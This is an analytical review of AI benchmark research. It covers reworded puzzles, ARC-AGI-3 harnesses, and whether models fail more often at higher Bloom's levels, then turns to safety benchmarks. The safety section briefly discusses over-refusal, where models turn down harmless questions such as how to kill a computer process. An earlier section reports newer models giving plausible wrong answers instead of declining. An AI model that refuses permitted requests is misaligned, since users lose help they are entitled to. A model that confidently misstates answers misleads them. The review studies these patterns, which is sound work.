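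| o1 | 87% | 60% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable. If they were, o3 would have solved 85 of the 97 original puzzles but only 47 of a subset of 64, which is impossible because it would need 38 correct answers on the other 33. The grading probably differed, since people checked the answers to all 97.

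Every model did better on the reworded versions, so the familiar wording caused some of the errors. It can't have caused all of them, because o1 still failed 41% of the reworded problems. Malek and colleagues tested no people, so the claim that these problems are easy is based on their judgement.

Smaller changes also lower scores. Malek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which common models did worse on GSM8K's school maths problems after the researchers changed the numbers or added irrelevant details. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score over varied versions of each prompt. On instructions about a response's word count, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and a stricter score of 88%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B had 83% and 40%.

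Two studies suggest that models can answer questions of a familiar kind without having seen those exact questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference between published questions and newly written ones, although scores near 100% left little room for a difference to show. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 mathematics items from South Korea's college entrance exam and found that GPT-5 did no worse on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training data ended, though one exam contributes only about 30 items. Familiarity hurts models most when a question closely resembles one with a different answer.

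### Many small steps

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues measured this kind of decline by making simple tasks longer. In one task, the model has to pick which of four assignments of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. With 16 variables, o1 got every formula right when the nesting was at most four levels deep, 73% at eight levels and 35% at twelve, where guessing would give 25%.

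Malek and colleagues describe tasks such as counting words and evaluating deeply nested formulas as tedious but easy for people. That is plausible for counting words, but many people would also make mistakes on a formula nested twelve levels deep. The size of the gap between people and models depends on which tools each can use, because a person can check each step on paper and a model allowed to run code can avoid the difficulty.

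Tasks about individual letters are also hard for models. Models process text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so they don't have direct access to a word's spelling. When Malek and colleagues asked seven models to count one letter in a paragraph, o1 was always right and the other six were right at most 30% of the time. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) uses word puzzles with rules about letters. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time. The models certainly knew the words, so they had trouble fitting them to the rule.

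### Misleading details

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 models on everyday questions in which a prominent detail distracts from an unstated requirement, such as needing to bring the car to a car wash. In an item response theory analysis, models had more trouble with missing prerequisites, like the absent car, than with broken rules or impossible timing.

*BrainBench* (2026) sorts similar questions into 20 categories. Models averaged 40% on questions with an implicit physical constraint, but 95% on questions about scale and growth. Stronger models usually did better, but on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, the small GPT-4o Mini scored 73% and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored 47%. Both percentages look like fractions of 15, so the models probably got 11 and 7 answers right out of 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

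*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compares models' answers to the same graduate economics exam problems with and without a red herring, which lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. The loss was largest on problems that the models had rated easy. This is partly because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Excluding the problems each model had never solved, the average loss was 17.1 points.

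### What makes exam questions hard for people

People also fall for misleading details. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) looked for the features that make items hard for people on two medical licensing exams, the USMLE and the PANCE. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 each exam's training items (466 and 370), grouped into five bands by real difficulty, and asked what the items in each band had in common. The model also wrote a rubric for comparing two items, based on 250 pairs from each exam that clearly differed in difficulty.

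| Pattern | PANCE (physician assistants) | USMLE (doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Clues that agree make an item easy | Daytime sleepiness and snoring fit the sleep apnoea named in the question, and obesity is its best-known risk factor | Fever, distant heart sounds and chest pain that eases on leaning forward all point to the pericardium |
| Misleading clues make it hard | The most striking detail doesn't decide the answer: a barely responsive drinker seems to need a breathing tube, but her gag reflex is intact and she needs fluids | A fact in the case supports a wrong answer: abnormal kidney values suggest renal failure, but the patient's medicines caused the problem |
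| Competing options make it hard | Several options are reasonable and one is best | The options are close relatives, such as two muscles from the same group |
| Facts that the case can't supply | Prominent | Less prominent |
| Combining several clues | Less prominent | Prominent, for example a medicine together with a trend in laboratory results |

None of the rubrics treated the length of the question, the number of options or the presence of images as a major source of difficulty. The last two differences between the exams may partly reflect their format. The median question has 420 characters before the options on the PANCE and 696 on the USMLE, so the USMLE has more room for clues that test-takers must combine.

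These patterns are hypotheses. They come from one model, no medical educators have checked them, and nobody has tested whether adding a misleading clue to an item makes examinees fail it more often. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the rubrics help models judge difficulty. With its own rubric, Claude Opus 5 placed new items in the right difficulty band more often, and its weighted kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on the USMLE and from 0.16 to 0.25 on the PANCE. But its ranking of the items didn't improve, and the other four commercial models ranked them less accurately with the rubric. The patterns could still be right, because the models may already have been using them without the rubric.

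Questions that require a fact the case can't supply are the clearest example of items that should be harder for people than for models. In one PANCE item, the test taker must identify which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper intrauterine device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body accumulates copper. The reasoning is short, but few courses teach the fact. A model that has read far more medical text than any student is more likely to know it, and under the PANCE rubric, judges shouldn't treat such items as easy just because the fact seems elementary to a language model. Xiong and colleagues didn't check whether models answer these items correctly more often than people do. Breadth of reading isn't a complete explanation, since *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, found that familiar answers are easier for models and people alike.

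On many expert tests, models now outscore nearly all human test-takers. The five models in the genetics study scored close to 100%. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On the Korean exam, at least 76% of students failed each of the 78 hardest items, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4% of all the items correctly, missing about two.

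### Unfamiliar pictures and rules

Some of the widest gaps in people's favor involve images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 visual tasks with five items each, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items and scored zero on 11 tasks. It solved two items without seeing the image. GPT-6 Astra came out after this test, so the gap may have narrowed.

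A model can also seem to beat people because of how the questions were selected. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), people and models judge physical events in videos. On the videos that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and the video model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%, which is close to chance. Random guessing will, on average, beat people on any set of two-choice questions selected because most people got them wrong.

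The gap between people and models has closed fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. An examinee has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. People could solve every game, though not necessarily every person solved them all.

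*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores examinees by comparing the number of actions they need for each level with a human baseline, rather than by pass rate. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A model that reaches the goal by trying everything therefore scores poorly.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model's score, as later corrected, was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it remembers between requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. With another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median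 person on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the difference between the two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. Part of the measured gap therefore came from memory, which people can use without any special arrangement. The memory features can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, though, because the Standard harness doesn't include them.

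Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) drew wide attention to models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks. They placed each item on a scale from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought the average person was to fail it, so the scale measures expected rather than actual difficulty.

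Models' accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, but almost no model had a range of easy questions it always got right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items in any of the five areas. Newer models also declined to answer much less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers to these patterns, not to overall accuracy, which rose.

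The study covered no reasoning models, and the newest model in it dates from 2023. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that such errors still happened, but not how often.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost every leading model made mistakes on almost every benchmark of simple tasks it tested, even after the researchers removed ambiguous items and wrong answer keys. People verified each error by hand. The cleaning matters because, when a model's score is nearly perfect, most of its apparent errors can come from the benchmark itself.

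Reasoning at length usually helps, but it can cause errors on easy items. In the Korean study, GPT-5.1 scored 8.8% when it had to answer at once and 93.2% with extended reasoning. Park and colleagues also found cases in which longer reasoning led a model away from a correct answer on an easier item. Malek and colleagues saw the same thing in their trivial puzzles, where a model reused steps from the harder original. Gemini 3 Pro made only about two errors on the Korean exam, which shows that overthinking can become rare, at least in school mathematics.

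Reliability also means solving the same task every time. *Claw-Eval* (2026) has models act as agents, using tools over many steps, and gives them three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once and 75.2% all three times. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, it would have solved only about 17% all three times. Its inconsistency was instead concentrated in about one task in six, which it solved on some attempts but not others. The tasks have no ratings of human difficulty, so the result doesn't show whether people would find those tasks easy.

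### A passing lag or different kinds of failure?

One view is that models merely lag behind people on some skills and will catch up. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this, because within six months the gap there shrank from nearly total to small or nonexistent, depending on the harness. The 97 puzzles also support it, since GPT-4o scored 56 points lower on the trivial versions than on the originals, while o3 scored only 13 points lower.

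On the other view, models and people fail for different reasons, so closing one gap between them doesn't make their remaining errors alike. The riddle experiment supports this view because memorising a riddle made models better at the original but worse at its altered version, whereas someone who was only less skilled would do worse on both.

New tests that people pass and models fail can't settle the question, because benchmark builders look for such tasks and will keep finding some as long as any remain, even if there are fewer each year.

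As models improve, they do not all seem to follow a single path toward answering like people. On the car wash questions, the weaker open models mostly failed the same items, while Claude Opus 4.7's errors were the least like any other model's. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, each of the two hardest items shown was solved by only one of ten models, and neither of those models was among the leaders, though this result rests on only two items.

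On the Korean exam, students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy between items when the models answered at once, but only 18% when they reasoned at length. The drop could be a ceiling effect, so scores below the ceiling are better evidence. Park and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy in which one model failed the items that most students had failed, while the other solved those items and missed ones that most students had got right.

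## Do models fail more often as the cognitive level rises?

Models usually score lower on higher-order questions, but their scores don't fall steadily from one level to the next. In most studies, the higher-level questions also differ in subject, length or format, so the level may not be the cause of the lower scores. Two teams rewrote existing questions to raise their level while keeping the content. Accuracy fell in both experiments, though much less for reasoning models. Format and scoring explain part of the fall.

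### Different questions at each level

Huber and Niklaus used their labels for 43 benchmark tasks to calculate models' average accuracy at each level. The table shows four of the ten models. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
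| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Flan-T5 XXL (two benchmarks only) | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

They conclude that models generally do better at the lower levels. The Remember column is weak evidence for this because it contains only the counting task, which hardly tests recall. Claude 3 Haiku got more than half of the counting questions wrong, partly because it misread them. When asked how many vegetables were on a list, it counted fruits that weren't on the list.

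The first three models also did better on Apply than on Understand, so the only clear drop is the 14 to 20 points from Apply to Analyze. Apply includes school maths and Analyze includes spotting sarcasm, so a model trained heavily on maths would show the same drop even if the level had no effect. Huber and Niklaus warn that tasks at the same level vary in difficulty and that longer inputs may cause mistakes.

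Earlier studies don't agree on a pattern. Shojaee and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in performance between lower-order and higher-order questions in neurophysiology. Two other teams found that models did worst in the middle of the taxonomy, and one of them, using the science benchmark SciEval, found that models were weakest at calculation. Herrmann-Werner and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's errors on a psychosomatic medicine exam were mostly at Remember and Understand. Those may be the levels of the mistakes rather than of the questions, since a model that misremembers a fact while working out a diagnosis makes a recall error on a higher-order question.

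Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions from all six levels. Language models helped write the questions, and people filtered them. The model scored 0.806 on Remember, 0.808 on Understand, 0.807 on Apply, 0.761 on Analyze, 0.675 on Evaluate and 0.765 on Create. Its scores on the first three levels were nearly identical, and it did better on Create than on Evaluate.

In the order of the 1956 taxonomy, which put Evaluation last, the scores are 0.806, 0.808, 0.807, 0.761, 0.765 and 0.675, close to a steady decline. Zhang and colleagues also trained three other versions of the model on different mixtures of questions, and all three did worst on Evaluate. This only weakly supports the old order, because the versions share a starting point and a test set. Marking could also explain the result, since a judgement has to match the answer key, while a marker may accept many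 different creations.

*EduEval* (2025), a benchmark for school education in China, reports a consistent performance gradient across six cognitive dimensions based on Bloom's taxonomy and Webb's Depth of Knowledge. Its more than 11,000 questions cover 24 types of task, including classifying classroom dialogue and scoring essays. These tasks differ in length and format as well as cognitive level, so the gradient doesn't show the effect of level alone.

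### Medical questions at three levels

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ADeLe, tried to keep medical knowledge constant while raising the cognitive level. In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, they tested 32 general models and eight medical ones at three levels modelled on a doctor's training.

- **Knowledge** consists of 3,611 multiple-choice questions from two existing collections of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.
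- **Application** rewrites each of those questions in six ways. Two are statements to judge true or false. Two give a proposed answer, which the model has to check and, if necessary, correct. The last two ask whether a list of options contains the right answer.
- **Scenario** uses 2,176 hospital records covering 42 diseases that also appear in the exam questions. The model orders examinations one after another, reads the results and gives a diagnosis.

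Raw accuracy would favour formats that are easy to guess, so the researchers corrected it:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

A model that guesses scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. The table gives the results in percent. The last column gives the share of correct diagnoses in the scenario task, regardless of which examinations the model ordered.

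| Model | Knowledge | Application | Scenario | Scenario, diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.3 | 19.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.8 | 45.0 | 16.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.3 | 39.0 | 17.8 | 38.1 |
| Phi-4 | 54.4 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.1 | 31.9 | 11.2 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 81.9 | 65.5 | 26.5 | – |
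| o3-mini (reasoning) | 81.3 | 64.5 | 15.1 | – |

Every model's score falls at each step, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues attribute to rising cognitive complexity. The second fall comes almost entirely from the scoring. On the scenario task, they multiply the point for a correct diagnosis by the share of the examinations in the patient's record that the model ordered. A model that reaches the right diagnosis with 30% of the recorded examinations scores 0.3 points, even if the rest were unnecessary. Without this multiplier, the first six models average about 42% on the scenario task, compared with 41% on the application questions.

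Choosing examinations is part of a doctor's work, so it is worth measuring. But the product of two shares is never higher than either one. A model with 70% on both would score about 49%, and this drop would not be evidence about the effect of cognitive level.

The first fall is more informative because the same exam questions underlie both levels, but its size varies greatly between the three formats. DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.1% on the original questions, 67.4% on checking and correcting an answer, 53.7% on true-or-false statements and 6.3% on whether the right answer was in the list. If guessing gives 50% on that last format, 6.3% corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 53%. A model that always answered yes would get half of these questions right, so a tendency to answer yes could explain much of the result.

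Rewriting a question also probably doesn't raise its cognitive level. "Which vitamin do people with scurvy lack?" and "People with scurvy lack vitamin C. True or false?" both require one fact. Most annotators would put some of the original MedQA questions above Remember, because they describe a patient and ask for the disease.

The researchers also gave 100 of the questions to four clinicians, who answered 68.8% correctly at the knowledge level, 54.2% at the application level and 23.5% at the scenario level. The researchers take this as evidence that the levels differ in "cognitive difficulty". The results do show that the questions get harder for people too at each level, but difficulty is not the same as cognitive demand, and the clinicians didn't judge what kind of thinking each question required.

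Zhou, Liu and colleagues conclude that model size matters more at higher cognitive levels, but this depends on how one measures the gap between larger and smaller models. Llama 3 70B scored 1.6 times as high as Llama 3 8B on knowledge and 3.4 times as high on application. In percentage points, the Llama gap grew only from 24 to 28, and the Qwen2.5 gap shrank from 21 to 19. On the scenario task, the gap was about 7 points for both families.

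Extra medical training raised scores by up to 15 points on the first two levels but did not significantly improve them on the scenario task. The researchers recommend focusing such training more on planning and asking for missing information. Differences in setup may also matter, since models saw five worked examples before each knowledge or application question but none before a scenario, which also took several turns of conversation.

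Reasoning models' scores fell less when the exam questions moved from knowledge to application. DeepSeek-R1 dropped 16 points, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it builds on, dropped 30.

### Rewriting the same question at a higher level

In *DeepQuestion*, Khoramfar, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro existing questions with their answers and had it write two harder versions of each. They used 60 English questions from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and 60 Persian physics questions from the Iranian university entrance exam.

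The first version, which targets Apply, hides the question in a story. A physics question about an object's position over time becomes a story about an environmental drone, with irrelevant details such as the weather. The calculation and answer stay the same.

The second version targets Evaluate and Create by reversing the task. If the original answer is x = 5t + t², the model has to write a physics problem whose solution is that equation. Unlike the multiple-choice "creative" questions in BloomBench and FLAME, this requires the model to write its own answer.

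One copy of Gemini drafts the prompt for these conversions, and another scores it from 0 to 10 and suggests improvements, until the score reaches about 8. A human expert then approves or rejects the prompt. The researchers also reviewed the converted questions by hand.

The answers for the stories are easy to check because each story has a known result. For the reversed task, Khoramfar and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini and the model that wrote the problem could both solve it correctly. They also had o4-mini compare the new problems with the originals on criteria such as the reasoning required, realism and clarity.

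The table shows the accuracy of three of the ten models they tested, in percent. Each question counts for 1.7 points.

| Model | Questions | Original | Story | Write a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 97 | 97 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | Maths | 98 | 100 | 37 |
| o4-mini | Maths | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Physics | 48 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Physics | 77 | 72 | 27 |
| o4-mini | Physics | 83 | 77 | 80 |

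The story version had little effect, and some models did slightly better on it. This is unsurprising for the maths questions, because Huber and Niklaus's annotators had already put GSM8K at Apply, and the story adds text and distractions without raising the cognitive level.

The paper's abstract reports a fall of up to 70 points, which came from the reversed task. No general-purpose model scored above 38% on that task. The reasoning models lost much less, reportedly between 8% and 30%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 30% in maths and 10% in physics, and Qwen3-32B lost 11% in both.

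One explanation is that a general-purpose model starts writing a problem before it has worked out which numbers will lead to the required answer. A reasoning model can try some numbers, check the result and start again. If this explanation is right, creating a problem is difficult mainly for models that have to answer immediately.

The check may also lower the scores of weaker models. Llama 3.3 solved only 48% of the original physics questions, so if it must solve its own problems, about half would fail the check even if they were perfectly written and no harder than the originals. This can't explain the fall in maths, where it solved 97% of the originals. The check is more lenient for o4-mini, which is both the writer and the strong solver, because it may miss the same flaw when writing a problem and when solving it.

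The researchers then translated the physics questions into English and the maths questions into Persian to test whether language explained the falls. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 still did much worse on the reversed task. However, o4-mini did not keep the order that the paper claims held for every model, with the originals easiest and the reversed task hardest. It did better on the reversed task than on the stories in Persian physics, and better on the stories than on the originals in English. Both differences are only one or two questions, so o4-mini's results show no clear effect of cognitive level.

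A question's cognitive level is harder to verify than its answer. In over half of the comparisons, o4-mini rated the original physics questions as requiring more reasoning than the new ones written by reasoning models. These ratings apply to the finished questions, and writing them could still be demanding. Khoramfar and colleagues do not report having annotators assign levels without knowing the intended ones.

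### When the level belongs to the prompt

*BloomWise* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2024) also reports accuracy at all six levels, but it varies the prompt and keeps the questions the same. It tests four models on 3,890 maths problems under six prompts. The Remember prompt tells the model to solve the problem by recalling facts or similar problems, the Apply prompt by using a known procedure, and the Create prompt by inventing a new approach. The model is meant to use "only cognitive skills associated with the specified Bloom's level".

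| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 79.3 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 81.0 |
| Understand | 80.1 | 76.4 | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Apply | 80.3 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 83.3 |
| Analyze | 80.7 | 75.9 | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| Evaluate | 79.2 | 73.7 | 60.4 | 81.6 |
| Create | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 79.7 |

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that Evaluate and Create remain challenging for the models. But the levels here describe the instructions in the prompt, and the problems require the same thing at every level. One problem asks how much shorter a candle gets between 1:00 and 5:00 if it loses 2 centimetres an hour. Asking for a novel approach doesn't make multiplying 2 by 4 creative work. Lower scores under the Create prompt may only mean that avoiding the usual method is a bad way to solve a school maths problem.

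They make the same mistake when they interpret Gemma's 57.7% under the Understand prompt as a possible weakness in comprehension. Gemma solved about 80% or more of the same problems under the other prompts, which would be impossible if it didn't understand them. The wording of the Understand prompt must have lowered the score, perhaps by leading the model to focus on explanations at the expense of the final calculation.

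The researchers developed the prompts mainly to improve accuracy, and they can help. Taking the most common answer from the six prompts gave an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, six attempts might beat one even if the prompts didn't refer to Bloom's taxonomy.

Their benchmarks also show that accuracy can fall a long way when the cognitive level stays the same. GSM-hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o mini solved 93.9% of GSM8K and 52.2% of GSM-hard. Both sets require the same procedures, so the 42-point drop comes from longer arithmetic. That drop is more than twice GPT-4's drop from Apply to Analyze in Huber and Niklaus's table.

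### Levels within a model's reasoning

Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BloomEval*, label the individual steps of a solution instead of only the question. Their benchmark has 94,602 maths problems, each with a level and a model solution whose steps also have levels. Recalling an inequality is Remember, for example, and using it to calculate a bound is Apply. For 14 models, they measured how often the reasoning had one of three flaws:

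- a *hierarchy break*, when the reasoning never reaches the level the problem requires;
- a *hierarchy jump*, when it skips a level in between;
- *overthinking*, when it goes beyond the required level.

| Flaw | Rate in correct answers | Rate in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy break | 7% to 16% | 25% to 44% |
| Hierarchy jump | 5% to 25% | 7% to 14% |
| Overthinking | 6% to 12% | 22% to 35% |

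Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the 14 models. Breaks and overthinking were much more common in wrong answers. This fits the idea that models fail when they can't reach the required level, but doesn't establish it. A break can't occur on a Remember problem, because there is no lower level to stop at, so if models fail more of the higher-level problems for any reason, breaks will be more common in wrong answers. Overthinking should then be rarer in wrong answers, because a solution can't exceed Create, the highest level. Since it was more common, the mix of problems can't explain everything.

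Duan and colleagues write that structural flaws occur more often with wrong answers, but 12 of the 14 models skipped levels of the hierarchy more often in correct ones. OpenAI's o1-mini did so in 24.5% of its correct answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. Strong models may leave out obvious steps, as people do when they write out a proof, so a missing step doesn't mean that the model couldn't perform it.

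*BloomEval* also has a table showing how accurately models name the cognitive level of a problem. Accuracy falls from the lower levels to the higher ones, with DeepSeek-R1, for instance, going from 57% at Remember to 38% at Create. The table doesn't measure whether models can solve the problems, so it is no evidence that they fail more often on Create problems.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test would change a question's cognitive level and keep its content, length, format and familiarity the same. One way is to write families of questions about a single passage. For example, every question in a family could begin with the lamp readings from the first chapter of this subject (1 amp at 2 volts, 2 amps at 4 volts and 2.4 amps at 6 volts) and have four answer options of similar length.

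| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Remember | Which equation links voltage, current and resistance? |
| Apply | What is the lamp's resistance at 6 volts? |
| Analyze | Which reading departs from Ohm's law? |
| Evaluate | A student took only the first two readings and concluded that the lamp always obeys Ohm's law. Which objection is strongest? |

The Remember question doesn't need the passage, but including it keeps the questions the same length. Create is missing because it doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, so it needs a separate comparison in which every question asks for written work.

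Familiarity can't be exactly equal across levels, because a model can't recall a fact it has never seen. A researcher can still use new wording and numbers in every question, and first test in several ways whether the model can recall the underlying fact, such as Ohm's law. Comparing levels only within the question families whose underlying fact the model can recall would separate missing knowledge from trouble using it.

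The Analyze question takes more calculation than the Apply question, so the number of steps needs its own control. Adding an Apply question that asks for all three resistances would show how much of any drop comes from the extra arithmetic. Annotators who don't know the intended levels should also label each question's level. People should answer the questions too, so that researchers can tell whether a drop is specific to models.

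The basic IRT formula can be extended to estimate the effect of level:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty of the family − effect of the level)))

If the effect of Remember is set to 0 and the effect of Analyze is 1, a model whose ability exceeds a family's difficulty by 2 answers the Remember question correctly 88% of the time and the Analyze question 73% of the time. An effect near 0, after accounting for the number of steps, would mean that cognitive level alone makes little difference.

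Such a test also needs many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level, it needs about 680 questions per level if the answers are independent. With 60, as in each half of DeepQuestion, the fall would have to be about 20 points for the test to detect it as reliably. Matching questions within families should reduce these numbers.

The existing studies meet the conditions to different degrees:

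| Comparison | Same content | Similar length | Same format | Level of the question rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Niklaus | No | No | No | Yes |
| Medical study, knowledge to application | Yes | Roughly | No | Doubtful |
| Medical study, application to scenario | Same diseases | No | No | Yes |
| DeepQuestion, stories | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| DeepQuestion, writing problems | Same topic and solution | No | No | Yes |
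| BloomWise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No comparison in which the level clearly rises keeps the length and format fixed. DeepQuestion's reversed task comes closest, because it keeps the topic and the solution. It would be more informative if models also had to reword each original question without changing its answer. Rewording has the same format and check as writing a new problem, but requires no invention. If general-purpose models did well at rewording and still failed to write new problems, the difficulty would lie in creating the problem rather than in producing a question that passes the check.

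## What do safety benchmarks demand of a model?

Safety benchmarks contain two kinds of item. Hazard-knowledge items test what a model knows about dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking. Behaviour items test how it responds, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime or repeats a common falsehood. Annotators can assign hazard-knowledge items a level in Bloom's taxonomy in the usual way, but behaviour items fit the taxonomy poorly because a model can understand a request and still respond badly.

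### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A WMDP question counts as Remember if it requires recalling a single fact and as Analyze if it requires working out why a procedure failed.

HarmBench, a behaviour test, consists of requests that a model should refuse. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the example of a request for an email that tricks somebody out of their banking details. Cognitive demand is the work needed to answer *properly*, and the proper response here is a refusal, which requires only understanding the request. An annotator who went by the verb would label the item Create, because the request is to write something, but that label would describe the work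 of a model that fails the item.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, separate a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The two also need different mathematics. In the basic IRT formula, more ability always means a better chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that too much of a tendency can hurt as much as too little. They therefore give each item a band of acceptable propensity, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

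P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and *a* sets how steeply the probability of success falls outside the band. *A* rescales the result so that this probability is 1 in the middle of the band.

One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). An examinee with too little risk aversion takes the 1% chance, and one with too much takes the $10. Their scale for risk aversion runs from −3 to +3, and this item's band is −3 to 1. If *a* is 1 before their adjustment for the width of the band, an examinee at −1 always succeeds, one at either limit succeeds about 54% of the time, one at 2 about 17% and one at 3 about 4%. If too much of a trait never lowers the chance of success, the band has no upper limit and the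 formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

A model with a strong tendency to refuse passes every item that contains a harmful request, but it also refuses harmless questions that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. No level of this tendency suits both kinds of item, so a model has to tell them apart to do well on both. This takes thought, particularly when a harmful request is disguised. Behaviour items therefore have some cognitive demand, but only in recognising the situation.

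A failure on a behaviour item can therefore come from a bad tendency or from poor understanding. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that existing tests mix the two, and they wrote their own questions to be easy enough that ability hardly matters. They then used prompts to push six families of models towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. Because prompts produced the tendencies, the results mainly show that the method can detect an induced shift. According to Romero and colleagues, the gain in prediction on existing benchmarks came from the tendency to answer without knowing, on tests where half the questions have no answer in the passage.

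### Missing labels

No widely used safety benchmark appears to publish a cognitive level for each item, so the share of safety items that test recall is unknown. The audits by Huber and Niklaus and by Zhang and colleagues covered only capability benchmarks.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a safety benchmark classified by cognitive demand, using all six levels of Bloom's revised taxonomy. It classifies listing vulnerabilities by name as Remember, finding the root cause of one as Analyze, and designing a new solution to an open-ended security problem as Create. However, it tests skill in a subject related to safety, and a high score is good for software security.

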